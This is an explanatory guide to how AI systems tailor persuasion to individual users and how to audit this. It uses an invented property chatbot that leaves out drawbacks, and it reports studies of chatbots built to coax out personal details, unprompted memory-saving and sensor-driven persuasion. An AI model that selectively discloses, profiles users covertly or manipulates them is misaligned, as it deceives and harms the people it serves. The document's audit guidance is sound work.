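# Personalised AI persuasion: how it works, how to audit it and how to limit it

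## What personalised AI persuasion is

Personalised AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to tailor a message to a particular person in order to change what that person believes or does. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* (2026) traces the idea of tailoring messages back to Aristotle. Software can now do it for anyone, cheaply, in the middle of a conversation.

In an invented example, a property website runs a chatbot assistant that answers questions about flats for sale, and the website earns a fee when a sale goes through. One flat is 64 square metres and on the third floor, with a south-facing living room, a station nine minutes' walk away, a night bus route under the bedroom window and a service charge of £310 a month. Two buyers ask about it. Maya works from home and has told the assistant that she wants light and quiet. Daniel commutes and has said that money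 is tight. The assistant tells Maya about a sunny living room with space for a desk by the window. It tells Daniel that the station is nine minutes away and that he could manage without a car. Both descriptions are true, but the assistant hasn't told Maya about the night bus or Daniel about the service charge.

### Four steps

The assistant did several things to produce those two answers, and an examiner would look for each of them in a different place.

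1. Learning preferences. The assistant found out what Maya and Daniel care about. They told it outright, though it might also have guessed from the listings they lingered over.
2. Selecting claims. Out of everything the website knows about the flat, the assistant picked a few facts for each buyer and dropped the rest.
3. Wording the claims. "Faces south" became "sunny". The direction of a window is an attribute, a fact that anyone can check. Sunniness is a feature, a selling point that draws on attributes and may hold to a greater or lesser degree. The distinction comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Realtor*, who built a system that writes property listings to suit individual buyers.
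4. Observing the response. Maya books a viewing, or asks about noise, or leaves. The assistant can use her reaction in its next message to her, and the website can use thousands of such reactions to change what the assistant tells everybody.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, the researchers whose work Kellogg Insight describes, divide the subject a little differently, into how a persuader gathers personal information, which kinds it gathers, how it turns them into a strategy, and how it delivers the message. That division suits someone surveying the research. When examining a single product, it helps to separate selection from wording, because they go wrong in different ways. A fact-checker who reads Maya's description sentence by sentence will find no errors, and will notice that the night bus was left out only by comparing the description with the full list of facts.

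### Persuasion, steering, tailoring and manipulation

Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, while leaving them free to refuse. Steering, a narrower term, means moving a user towards a belief or choice that the system or its operator (the company or person that deploys the system and sets its instructions) has fixed in advance. Tailoring, or personalisation, means changing the content of a message according to a user profile, which is what the system has recorded or inferred about one user. The profile may be a written file, or it may be implicit in how the conversation so far affects the next answer.

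An assistant can tailor without steering, for example by showing Maya quiet flats because she asked for them. If it pushes the same sponsored flat at every visitor, it is steering without tailoring. Most of the concern is about assistants that do both, which is probably also where most of the money is.

A workable definition of manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, though people dispute where its boundary lies. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* argues that matching a message to someone's personality without their awareness or control is arguably already manipulative. On that view, the assistant may have manipulated Maya even if everything it told her was true. A salesperson would reply that every good shop assistant does the same, and the tests that philosophers and regulators have proposed do not all give the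 same answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that scientific understanding of how AI manipulation works is limited.

### The software, and how experiments isolate an effect

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a vast amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The operator places a system prompt, which the user doesn't see, before the user's question. It contains standing instructions such as "recommend only flats on our books". For example, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns in the American midterm elections gave language models approved material, told them how to engage voters, and had them exchange text messages with the public.

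Chat memory is a store of notes from earlier conversations, which the software gives the model when the user returns. Without it, the model would start each conversation with only the information about Maya that the operator had supplied. Operators can also decide which of their functions may use memory. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI chooses the advertisements in ChatGPT from the topic of the current conversation and doesn't use past chats or memories. This limits the information used to choose advertisements, though a single conversation about buying a home can contain a lot of personal detail.

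It takes experiments to find out whether any of this influences people. Suppose the property website wants to know whether tailoring produces more viewings. It randomly assigns 3,000 buyers to three equal groups. The first gets the bare facts, the second gets a generic message, and the third gets a tailored description. A generic message is a description that tries to persuade but was written without any knowledge of the recipient. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else, so a gap in viewings too large for luck to explain must come from the descriptions. Comparing Maya with Daniel wouldn't show the effect of tailoring, because they differ in many other ways. Comparing buyers who told the assistant a lot with buyers who told it little would be hardly better, because those who said more were probably keener to begin with.

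Suppose 20% of the people who saw the bare facts book a viewing, compared with 30% for the generic description and 32% for the tailored one. The tailored description beats the bare facts by 12 percentage points, but only 2 of those points come from tailoring. With a thousand people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a 2-point gap, so studies of tailoring need either a great many participants or a large effect.

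Some researchers add a group that receives messages tailored to the wrong attributes. If these messages persuade as well as correctly tailored ones, matching the message to the recipient makes no difference. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write some messages for the recipient's actual political and demographic attributes and others for the wrong ones. The correctly tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. Other experiments have found an advantage for tailoring, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

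### From mailing lists to Cambridge Analytica

Direct marketers, who write to chosen people instead of advertising to everyone, were sorting recipients for decades before software could write the messages. At first they sorted people by demographics such as age, income and address. Psychographic targeting sorts people by interests, values or personality instead, and it caused alarm early. In 1957 the journalist Vance Packard reported that psychologists at a large American agency were working out how to find anxious, hostile or passive people and aim messages at them. *Choice Hygiene for "Consumer Neuroscientists"*, which quotes the passage, remarks that the outrage now looks naive, since marketers everywhere use personality profiles.

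Political campaigning developed in the same way. Ronald Reagan's team stressed one set of positions to born-again Christians and another to people on high incomes, choosing positions that each audience shared. This is selective disclosure, which means stating some true facts and leaving out others to influence a belief, as the assistant did with the flat. Campaign mail specialists such as Hal Malchow then brought in data on individual voters, and by 2004 the Republican Party's database held about 168 million entries. The practice became known as microtargeting.

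Cambridge Analytica made personalised persuasion notorious. The firm was the public face of SCL, a British group, and sold voter profiling to American campaigns. In late 2013 or early 2014, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), it learned of research suggesting that Facebook profiles could predict personality. It went into business with Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic whose Facebook app could collect data from its users and from their friends who had not used it. Users were told that the app would not download their names or other identifying information, but it collected Facebook IDs from at least 250,000 of them, along with IDs, names and other information from 50 to 65 million of their friends. Cambridge Analytica never answered the FTC's complaint and so, under the agency's rules, waived its right to contest the charges.

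The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), Britain's data protection regulator, worked out what happened next from seized computers and some 700 terabytes of material. Kogan combined answers to a personality quiz with users' "likes" to model the personality traits of the users and their friends. SCL obtained the results for about 30 million American voters and matched them by name, date of birth and location to a larger database of voter and consumer records it already held. It then scored everyone for partisanship and similar traits, and looked for groups of similar people that a campaign might target with advertisements.

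The regulators established that there had been deception and profiling on a very large scale. Neither of them measured whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote, and much of what the ICO found counts against the popular story of the firm's power to persuade. The methods were mostly standard and available for anyone to download. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". The firm's own staff were sceptical, and some worried about what their leaders were telling the public. The marketing claim of over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults looked exaggerated. The ICO suspected that some of the data informed campaigning in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

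Accounts of Cambridge Analytica's role in the Brexit referendum still disagree. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) write that the company was involved in the Vote Leave campaign. The ICO found no involvement in the referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU. It also pointed out that Kogan's data on American voters could not have been useful in the referendum. The ICO had the servers, so its account deserves more weight. The confusion may come from AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked for both SCL and Vote Leave.

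Better evidence on the technique comes from a Facebook field experiment by Matz and colleagues with more than 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to a predicted personality changed what people bought. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* summarises the experiment and adds that the experimenters never claimed they could target every individual successfully.

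MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes a more direct test in politics, which Ben Tappin and colleagues ran in 2022. They first showed over 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements for it, to learn which advertisement worked on whom. Then they showed more than 5,000 others either the basic information, a random advertisement, the one that had done best overall, or one that a statistical model chose based on one to four of the viewer's characteristics. Choosing by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. Using more characteristics added nothing. The 70% is a relative gain, so the absolute gain is still small when the original effect is small. The advantage also differed considerably between the two policies and shrank in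 a second experiment. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting was often worth doing but "clearly not mind control".

### What conversation changes

Tappin's model had to pick from a set of finished videos, but a language model can write a separate message for each person at very little cost. Teeny, speaking to Kellogg Insight, calls this the "industrialization of influence". Unlike a brochure, a chatbot can also find out that Maya cares about noise by asking her. Most people would see the question as good service, and it may well be.

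The third difference is speed. If Maya replies that she is a light sleeper, the assistant can turn to the night bus or the double glazing in its next sentence. In a chat, it can repeat the cycle of learning, selecting, wording and observing every few seconds, whereas a campaign used to need months and several departments to complete it.

American campaigns already work this way. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) describes bots that discuss policy with thousands of voters at once and record what each wants, so that the campaign can tailor later messages. A person usually writes the first text, and the bot takes over when someone replies. A partner at one vendor told NPR that 5 to 10% of recipients reply and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten texts or more, which is between one in 200 and one in 50 of all recipients. Teeny thinks that AI is for now more useful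 for deciding who should see an advertisement than for personalising its content.

### Who wants the steering

Sellers have an obvious interest in persuading people. By October 2026, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. A month earlier, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, the company had announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. Political campaigns want votes, and an employer might want staff to accept a new shift pattern or join the pension scheme.

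A health service might want to persuade parents to vaccinate their children. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites work in which people rated vaccination messages by GPT-3, an early language model, as more effective than official guidance, though the ratings don't show whether the messages led to more vaccinations. Sometimes users themselves want to be persuaded, as when they install an app to change a habit. *Can Personalization Persuade*, a study of notifications in such an app, draws on the concept of a persuasion profile, an estimate of which methods of persuasion work on one individual. The software can build this profile from a questionnaire or by tracking how the person responds to persuasion.

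A persuasion profile would be just as useful to someone selling loans, who could use the same technique and the same data. Because Maya's profile notes that she wants quiet, the assistant could warn her about the night bus before she spends a Saturday viewing the flat, or it could deliberately never mention the bus.

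## Establish what the system knows about a user and how it learned it

The home-search assistant gave Maya and Daniel different facts because it had a different profile of each of them, so an audit starts with those profiles. Maya's might contain a sentence she typed, a guess based on the listings she spent longest viewing, a note from a conversation in the spring and, if she tours the flat in a headset, her heart rate. Some of this is much more reliable than the rest, and she can see only a little of it. For each entry, an auditor needs to know where it came from, when the system recorded it and which answers have used it since. An entry such as "wants quiet" is nearly useless as evidence if the record doesn't show whether Maya said it or the system guessed it.

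### Direct questions and ratings

The assistant can ask Maya directly, as AI Realtor does when it interviews a buyer before writing a listing. The record then consists of questions and answers. Maya knows what she said, but not how the website will use it.

A chatbot can also ask for more than it needs. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three language models with four conversation styles. One style was an ordinary assistant. The other three sought personal details: one openly, one after giving some useful help, and one while offering sympathy and stories about other people. The chatbots built to seek personal details collected significantly more than the ordinary ones. The sympathetic style worked best, and people rated it almost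 as harmless as the ordinary assistant. Larger models collected more without making people much warier. All three models were far weaker than today's.

A user's comfort is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot asks only for what it needs. An auditor can use the system prompt and a sample of conversations to match each of the chatbot's questions to the search or service that used the answer. If the assistant asks Maya how soon she must leave her current flat, and no search result depends on her answer, the operator should explain who wanted that information.

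Ratings can be accurate and still reveal little. Suppose Maya rates light, quiet, price and transport five out of five for importance. She means it, but the assistant has learned almost nothing, because no flat she can afford has all four. It needs to know how much of one she would give up for another, so it has to make her choose between them.

### Adaptive questions

An adaptive questioner picks each question based on earlier answers. To do this properly, it needs a model of how people choose, a rule for learning from each choice, and a way to predict which question will reveal the most.

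Suppose Maya has just arrived and has said nothing about herself. The assistant allows for two kinds of buyer, one who mainly wants quiet and one who mainly wants good transport. It shows her flat A, on a silent street twenty minutes from the station, and flat B, beside the station on a busy road. The Bradley–Terry model, which Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, also take as their starting point, gives each option a score for how well it suits the buyer and turns the two scores into a probability:

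P(buyer picks A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the scores, and exp(a) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power a. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. These probabilities allow for people not always picking what suits them best. If a quiet-seeking buyer scores A at 3 and B at 1, they pick A 88% of the time. If a transport-seeking buyer scores A at 1 and B at 2, they pick A 27% of the time.

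Maya picks A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate. If the assistant started at 50% for each kind of buyer, then

P(quiet, given A) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77

If she had picked B, the estimate for quiet would have dropped to 14%. If she picks the quiet flat again from a second, similar pair, the estimate rises to 91%.

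To compare questions before asking them, the assistant needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which for two possibilities with probabilities p and q is −p log₂ p − q log₂ q. The unit is the bit. A 50–50 guess has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has none. After an answer of A the assistant would have 0.785 bits of uncertainty left, and after an answer of B it would have 0.585. It expects A with probability 0.575 and B with probability 0.425, so the uncertainty it expects to have left is

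0.575 × 0.785 + 0.425 × 0.585 = 0.70 bits

The question is expected to remove 0.30 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. This is its expected information gain, and the assistant asks whichever question has the highest. Asking the user to choose between two flats on different floors of the same building would be a poor question. If quiet-seekers pick the upper flat 62% of the time and transport-seekers 50%, the expected gain is about 0.01 bits.

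Asking Maya directly whether quiet or transport matters more would gain 0.71 bits, if people answer correctly 95% of the time. This is much more informative than offering her a choice, provided that people know their own preferences. Often they don't, which gives designers a good reason to use choices anyway. Designers may also have a worse reason, which is that Maya may not notice she is answering a question.

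A weakness of this arithmetic is that it divides all the probability among the possibilities on the designer's list. If Maya picked both quiet flats for their balconies, the assistant still puts 91% on quiet, because balconies were never on the list. She sees the two flats but not that estimate. The same arithmetic would work with a list of "in a hurry" and "not in a hurry", and the assistant would then pick the question that best exposes a weak bargaining position. An auditor should therefore request the list, the starting probabilities and the questions that the system considered but didn't ask.

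A language model usually asks whatever question its training and instructions make likely, without running this calculation, and it can easily miss what matters. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The study turned ten existing sets of problems, from mathematics to social situations, into conversations with simulated users. Each user had preferences about explanations, such as how much jargon or sympathy to include, and only some of these mattered for any one problem. The simulated users answered the model's questions but volunteered nothing, and the model had at most five turns.

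An answer's score is a weighted sum of its ratings on the user's preferences. If a user gives plain language a weight of 0.7 and sympathy 0.3, an answer rated 4 out of 5 for plain language and 2 for sympathy scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4. Each model answered with no information about the user, after asking its own questions, and with the user's full list of preferences. Li and colleagues placed the answers given after questioning on a scale where 0 matches the uninformed answer and 100 matches the fully informed one. Of the 210 results (21 models on ten tasks), 61, or 29%, fell below zero. In those cases, a generic answer given without asking questions would have suited the user better.

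The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Those that asked more questions generally did better, with a correlation of 0.445, but forcing them to ask more improved the fit on social problems and worsened it in mathematics and science. Personalising also lowered accuracy. The models solved 65.2% of problems when they ignored the user, 61.8% when they had the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask.

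Newer models have since replaced all 21. The users were simulated, their preferences concerned only how things were explained, and human annotators agreed only moderately on which preferences mattered for a problem. Still, an assistant that asks questions may not have understood the answers. Li and colleagues' comparison with the uninformed answer is easy to repeat on any product.

### Past choices

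Maya's history on the website shows that she opened some listings, saved a few and skipped the rest. Nobody asked her to explain these many choices, but software can search them for a pattern. Yu and colleagues searched for patterns in people's choices between pairs of AI answers, using a library of 42 labels such as "concise", "empathetic" and "principled".

To explain one choice, their method adds a label to the original request and measures how much this raises the model's probability of writing the answer the person preferred, relative to the one they rejected. It tries all 42 labels and keeps the best, then tries each of the remaining 41 alongside it and keeps the best again, then picks a third label the same way. This greedy search takes the biggest gain at each step and never revisits an earlier choice. It needs 123 trials, while checking every set of three labels would need 11,480.

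Greedy selection can miss the best set of labels, but Yu and colleagues prove that if adding a label never lowers the score, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − exp(−γ) of the best possible score. Here γ lies between 0 and 1 and is high when labels don't depend on one another for their effect. When γ = 1, the greedy set is guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible score.

The method keeps separate labels for each request because a person's preferences can vary between requests. One person in the data preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe but flowing prose for advice on last-minute revision. When a new request arrives, the software finds the most similar earlier one and reuses its labels. In tests on held-back choices from PRISM, a collection of human comparisons, the method identified the preferred answer about 66% of the time. Simply giving the model the person's history achieved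 55 to 59%, and random guessing would achieve 50%. On a second collection, the method scored between 60 and 66%. Each run used only ten people.

A website could show Maya a short list of labels, and an auditor could check it. But a label is kept because it changes what the model writes, and it may have little to do with why she made the choice. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had language models describe a person who would prefer one answer to another. GPT-4o could identify the intended answer 91% of the time from descriptions by the largest Llama model they tested. The models could also describe someone who would prefer the answer that most people had rejected, and the Llama model did so almost as accurately. GPT-4o was the only judge in this test, and nobody consulted the people who had made the choices.

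So software can supply a plausible reason for whichever option a user chooses. An auditor should ask for the choices themselves and whatever else was on the screen at the time. Maya's click on flat A is weak evidence of what she prefers if the other listings were all above her budget.

### Posts and chat histories

People reveal a lot about themselves while asking for help with something else. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, mostly about work, education, habits and mood. The typical user had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history. Users rarely stated their age or gender directly.

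Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which people described themselves outright, and used Llama-3.3-70B to predict the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often a prediction is right with the share of true cases it finds. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the signal for country and gender. For 212 Indian users, the team also had search and video records. Chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. Voting preference was hard to predict from any of the sources, with a top score of 0.52.

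Personality is even harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained classifiers on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to place each person in one of three levels of a trait. For extraversion, in chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. The highest accuracy was 60%, according to Desmarais's (2026) news report, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. In earlier work, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), language models read people's posts and other writing and produced personality scores that correlated at about 0.25 to 0.40 with the people's own questionnaire answers. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people. Such estimates may be useful to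 a company with millions of users, but they are an unreliable description of Maya.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that combining predictions from many of a user's posts made guesses about their political alignment substantially more accurate. The models made more confident predictions when posts contained overtly political words, but also when they mentioned Taylor Swift or Tesla. A chatbot may therefore be able to infer a user's politics even if they never discuss politics with it.

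A persuader needs to know which arguments will work on Maya, and her personality is useful only if it helps predict that. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) at Seoul National University tried to predict directly which arguments would work on a person. Their data came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers could draw on an average of 784 earlier posts and comments per poster.

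The group's system reads the new post and writes a search query for what would be useful to know about the poster. For a post on health care, the query might be about whether the poster puts individual freedom above collective benefit. The system retrieves the records that best match the query and condenses them into a short profile. A separate model then reads the profile, the post and one comment, and predicts whether the comment earned a delta. Park and colleagues trained the profile-writing model by favouring profiles that led to correct predictions, so they didn't have to define in advance what makes a profile good.

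With Llama-3.3-70B as the predictor, F1 rose from 0.328 without a profile to 0.466 with one. For two smaller models, it rose by 0.054 and 0.026. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because F1 depends on how readily a model answers yes. A fairer measure is how often a model ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one. For Llama-3.3-70B this rose only from 65% to 68%, and for GPT-4o mini it fell slightly.

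Two of the group's other results matter more to an auditor. Profiles made of demographic facts did worse than the trained ones with every model, so removing age and gender from a profile may leave most of its persuasive value intact. The most useful records also varied by model, and on average only about 1.25 of the top five for one model were also in the top five for another. A trained profile therefore describes a person in terms of what is useful to one model, so an audit of it no longer applies when the operator changes the model.

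Maya can't see what the system has inferred from her messages, though she can reread the messages themselves. The inference may not be stored anywhere, because a language model can make it while writing an answer. An auditor should therefore request the full text the model received before each answer, along with any labels the operator keeps.

### Stored memory and advertising

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have chat memory. They save some notes when a user asks them to, and others when they infer that the notes will be useful.

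The second kind is much more common, at least in ChatGPT. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 conversations from volunteers in the same four countries. They searched the user's message before each saved memory for requests such as "remember this", in four languages and allowing for misspellings, and found none in over 95% of cases. A keyword search will miss some unusual requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion. OpenAI's documentation, by contrast, described this version of memory as directed by the user. About a fifth of the conversations contained personal health information, and the memories tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits.

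The volunteers donated their histories in February 2026, and the audit covers what OpenAI now calls legacy memory. Zaman and Hoque quote the company's 2026 announcement of a replacement called Dreaming, a background process that lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations" and combine what it learns. Under the old design, each saved memory appeared in the user's exported data next to the message that prompted it, which made the count possible. An auditor of any newer system should check that a similar record exists. If the software rewrites its summary of Maya every night, the current version won't show what the summary contained on the day she viewed the flat.

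Advertising needs a separate check. OpenAI says it does not use memories to choose advertisements, but memory can still shape the answer that appears above the advertisement. Privacy policies also change often, so a dated copy is useful evidence, along with a list of every function that can read the memory store and logs of when each one read it. A simple test is to delete a note and see whether the answers still reflect it.

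### Sensors

Maya typed her messages, but headsets, watches and earbuds can supply information she never chose to communicate, and that information changes from minute to minute.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, a team at Adelaide University fitted 24 people with a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person held four conversations with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their stated opinions. In just two of the conversations, the software gave the model the readings and told it to adapt to the person's apparent state. Participants learned only halfway through that their readings were being used this way.

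Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensor readings and 2.33 when it didn't. After they learned about it, the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Because the conversations after disclosure always came second, tiredness or familiarity could also explain the drop. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side 25 times out of 47 with sensing and 12 out of 46 without.

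Those effects are large for a small experiment, but they don't establish that the chatbot could read anyone's feelings, because it always received the readings and the instruction to adapt together, and either could be responsible. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all the replies when the model had both, in 15% when it had only the instruction and in 3% when it had only the readings. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which may be persuasive in themselves. Adding a group whose chatbot had the same instruction but received a stranger's heart rate could separate these explanations. If that chatbot persuaded people equally well, it would suggest that the effect came from the change in writing style and not from the user's own readings.

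Telling people about a sensor doesn't show them how the system uses its readings. One participant knew about the readings but still "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with them. The researchers recommend logs that show which signals were available, when the software passed them to the model and which adaptation instructions were active at the time. They also recommend giving users a mode without sensing that removes those instructions as well as the data.

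### How profiles go wrong

The most common fault in a profile is probably that it is out of date. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) favours personalisation but points out that preferences shift with expertise, urgency and mood, so a fixed profile can't reflect those changes. Even a profile that updates can be slow to change, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Suppose Maya has picked the quiet flat five times out of five, which puts the estimate for quiet at 99.7%. She then takes a job across the city and picks a flat by the station. The estimate falls only to 98%, and she would have to make four such choices in a row before the assistant favoured transport. Designers can avoid this by giving old evidence less weight, and an auditor can check whether they did by simulating a user whose preferences suddenly change.

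Stereotypes are harder to correct. In Zaman and Garimella's experiment, the model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, and it got the country wrong for about half the Pakistani users, often placing them in the United States or Britain. Its written explanations show that it took technical questions as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in anything current as a sign of someone young. The overall score of 0.76 for gender doesn't show the gap between men and women, so an auditor should insist on error rates for each group.

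Models sometimes guess from very little evidence. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models guessed gender just as accurately for suspended accounts as for active ones, which suggests they relied mostly on the name. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models inferred a user's race, gender, age, income or disability and then drew on stereotypes in their responses. It warns that users may not know they have been profiled. Daniel would not know that the assistant had stopped showing him garden flats because it took him for a student.

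The last fault can occur even when every entry is recent and came from the user. Yu and colleagues draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people construct their preferences to suit the task in front of them, rather than starting with a finished set. If so, asking about a preference can help create it. Maya may not have thought about noise until the assistant showed her a silent street and a busy road, and by the third such pair she may sincerely believe that she wants quiet most. A website with many quiet flats to sell could do this deliberately, without telling her anything false.

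An experiment can test whether the system's opening questions shape the preferences recorded in users' profiles. The operator randomly assigns new visitors to opening questions about noise, transport or space, and later asks everyone to rank the same list of features. If visitors first asked about noise rank quiet much higher than the others do, the questions produced some of the preference for quiet recorded in their profiles.

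## Trace how preferences change the claims a system makes

Maya's profile records that she wants quiet. The assistant then chooses which facts about the flat to include in the description she reads, and in most products nobody can look up how it chooses. AI Realtor is a partial exception because Wu and colleagues wrote the selection step as a formula and published its settings. They also tested the descriptions on people who knew the local housing market.

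### Scoring the features

AI Realtor starts from about 50,000 listings on Zillow, an American property website, each with a description written by a human realtor. A language model extracted 112,688 keywords from the descriptions. The researchers merged near-duplicates and dropped any keyword that appeared in fewer than 50 descriptions, which left 1,114 keywords. A second model sorted these into a hierarchy of roughly 40 features, such as lighting, storage, and access and transportation.

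Next, a model marked which features each realtor had mentioned, and the researchers trained a small neural network to predict those marks from the home's attributes alone. For any home, the network gives every feature a score from 0 to 1, which Wu and colleagues call its intensity, s. A third-floor flat with a south-facing living room might score 0.62 for "bright". AI Realtor counts a feature as marketable if s reaches a threshold, α. The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.5, which agreed best with human labels.

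The score of 0.62 is closer to the chance that a realtor would call such a flat bright than to a measurement of brightness. If realtors habitually call gloomy flats bright, the network will learn to do the same, and its measured accuracy won't fall. On listings held back from training, accuracy was 69% overall, about 78% for concrete features such as layout and 61% for subjective ones such as ambience. The researchers trained the network only on listings with many likes per view, so the scores are skewed towards whatever realtors write about popular homes. To check whether flats that score above 0.5 are actually bright, an auditor could take a light meter to a sample of them.

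Few of the features describe drawbacks, because they come from sellers' vocabulary. The condensed list that Wu and colleagues publish has entries for condominium fees and homes that need work, but none for noise. It includes "bus stop" as a keyword under access and transportation, so the night bus outside Maya's bedroom would most likely count in the flat's favour. In the example that follows, the property website has added "quiet" to the list.

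### Adjusting the scores for the buyer

Before writing anything, AI Realtor interviews the buyer. The buyer rates the importance of price, location, amenities, size and investment value, sets a price range and a number of bedrooms, and then rates five listings and gives reasons. A language model playing the part of a realtor uses these answers to guess which features the buyer cares about. Finally, the buyer rates the importance of each of those features from 1 to 5. That rating is r, and AI Realtor keeps a feature if

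s + c(r − r0) ≥ α

Here r0 is the baseline rating, which leaves the score unchanged, and c is the weight of each rating point above or below it. This example uses c = 0.1 and r0 = 3, which are illustrative values, not the researchers' own. Maya gives quiet a 5, light and storage a 3, and transport a 1. Daniel gives transport and storage a 5, light a 3, and quiet a 1.

| Feature | s | Maya's rating | Maya's adjusted score | Daniel's rating | Daniel's adjusted score |
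|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.62 | 3 | 0.62, kept | 3 | 0.62, kept |
| Quiet | 0.45 | 5 | 0.65, kept | 1 | 0.25, dropped |
| Near transport | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40, dropped | 5 | 0.80, kept |
| Storage | 0.35 | 3 | 0.35, dropped | 5 | 0.55, kept |

Without ratings, the assistant would tell both buyers that the flat is bright and near transport. With ratings, it tells Maya that the flat is bright and quiet, and tells Daniel that it is bright, is near transport and has good storage.

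The assistant told Maya that a flat with a night bus under the bedroom window is quiet. The evidence for "quiet" fell short of the threshold, and the claim passed only because she had said how much she wanted a quiet flat. The storage claim in Daniel's description passed for the same reason. The assistant also left the station out of Maya's description, despite good evidence for it, because she gave transport a 1. That omission may not matter to her until she changes jobs.

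Rearranging the formula shows that the assistant will call a flat quiet if s is at least α − c(r − r0). This threshold is 0.3 for a buyer who rates quiet at 5, 0.5 for one who rates it at 3 and 0.7 for one who rates it at 1, so the word "quiet" is least reliable for the buyer who cares most about it. Suppose the scores for quiet are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the website's flats. The assistant would describe 70% of them to Maya as quiet, with an average score of 0.65, but only 30% to Daniel, with an average of 0.85.

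A larger c makes this problem worse. At c = 0.25, a rating of 5 for quiet adds 0.5 to the score, which is enough for the assistant to call any flat quiet, even if s is zero. If an operator uses a rule like this one, c is probably the first number to ask for.

There is a reasonable case for using ratings, since a description has room for only a few points and it makes sense to choose ones the reader cares about. But how much Maya cares about quiet is separate from how quiet the flat is, and a formula that adds the two lets a strong preference make up for weak evidence. A designer could avoid this by using ratings only to reorder claims that have already passed the threshold.

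### The settings in the published system

The system Wu and colleagues tested shows very little of this problem. Their appendix gives the settings as c = 0.01 and r0 = 2, so the top rating adds 0.03 to a score and the bottom rating subtracts 0.01. Maya's score for quiet would rise only to 0.48 and her score for transport would fall only to 0.59. With α at 0.5, the assistant would tell both buyers that the flat is bright and near transport, and the interview would not have changed the selection.

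In the experiment, however, AI Realtor selected the ten features with the highest adjusted scores instead of using a fixed α. A rating could therefore change the selection only by swapping two features near tenth place whose original scores were less than 0.04 apart.

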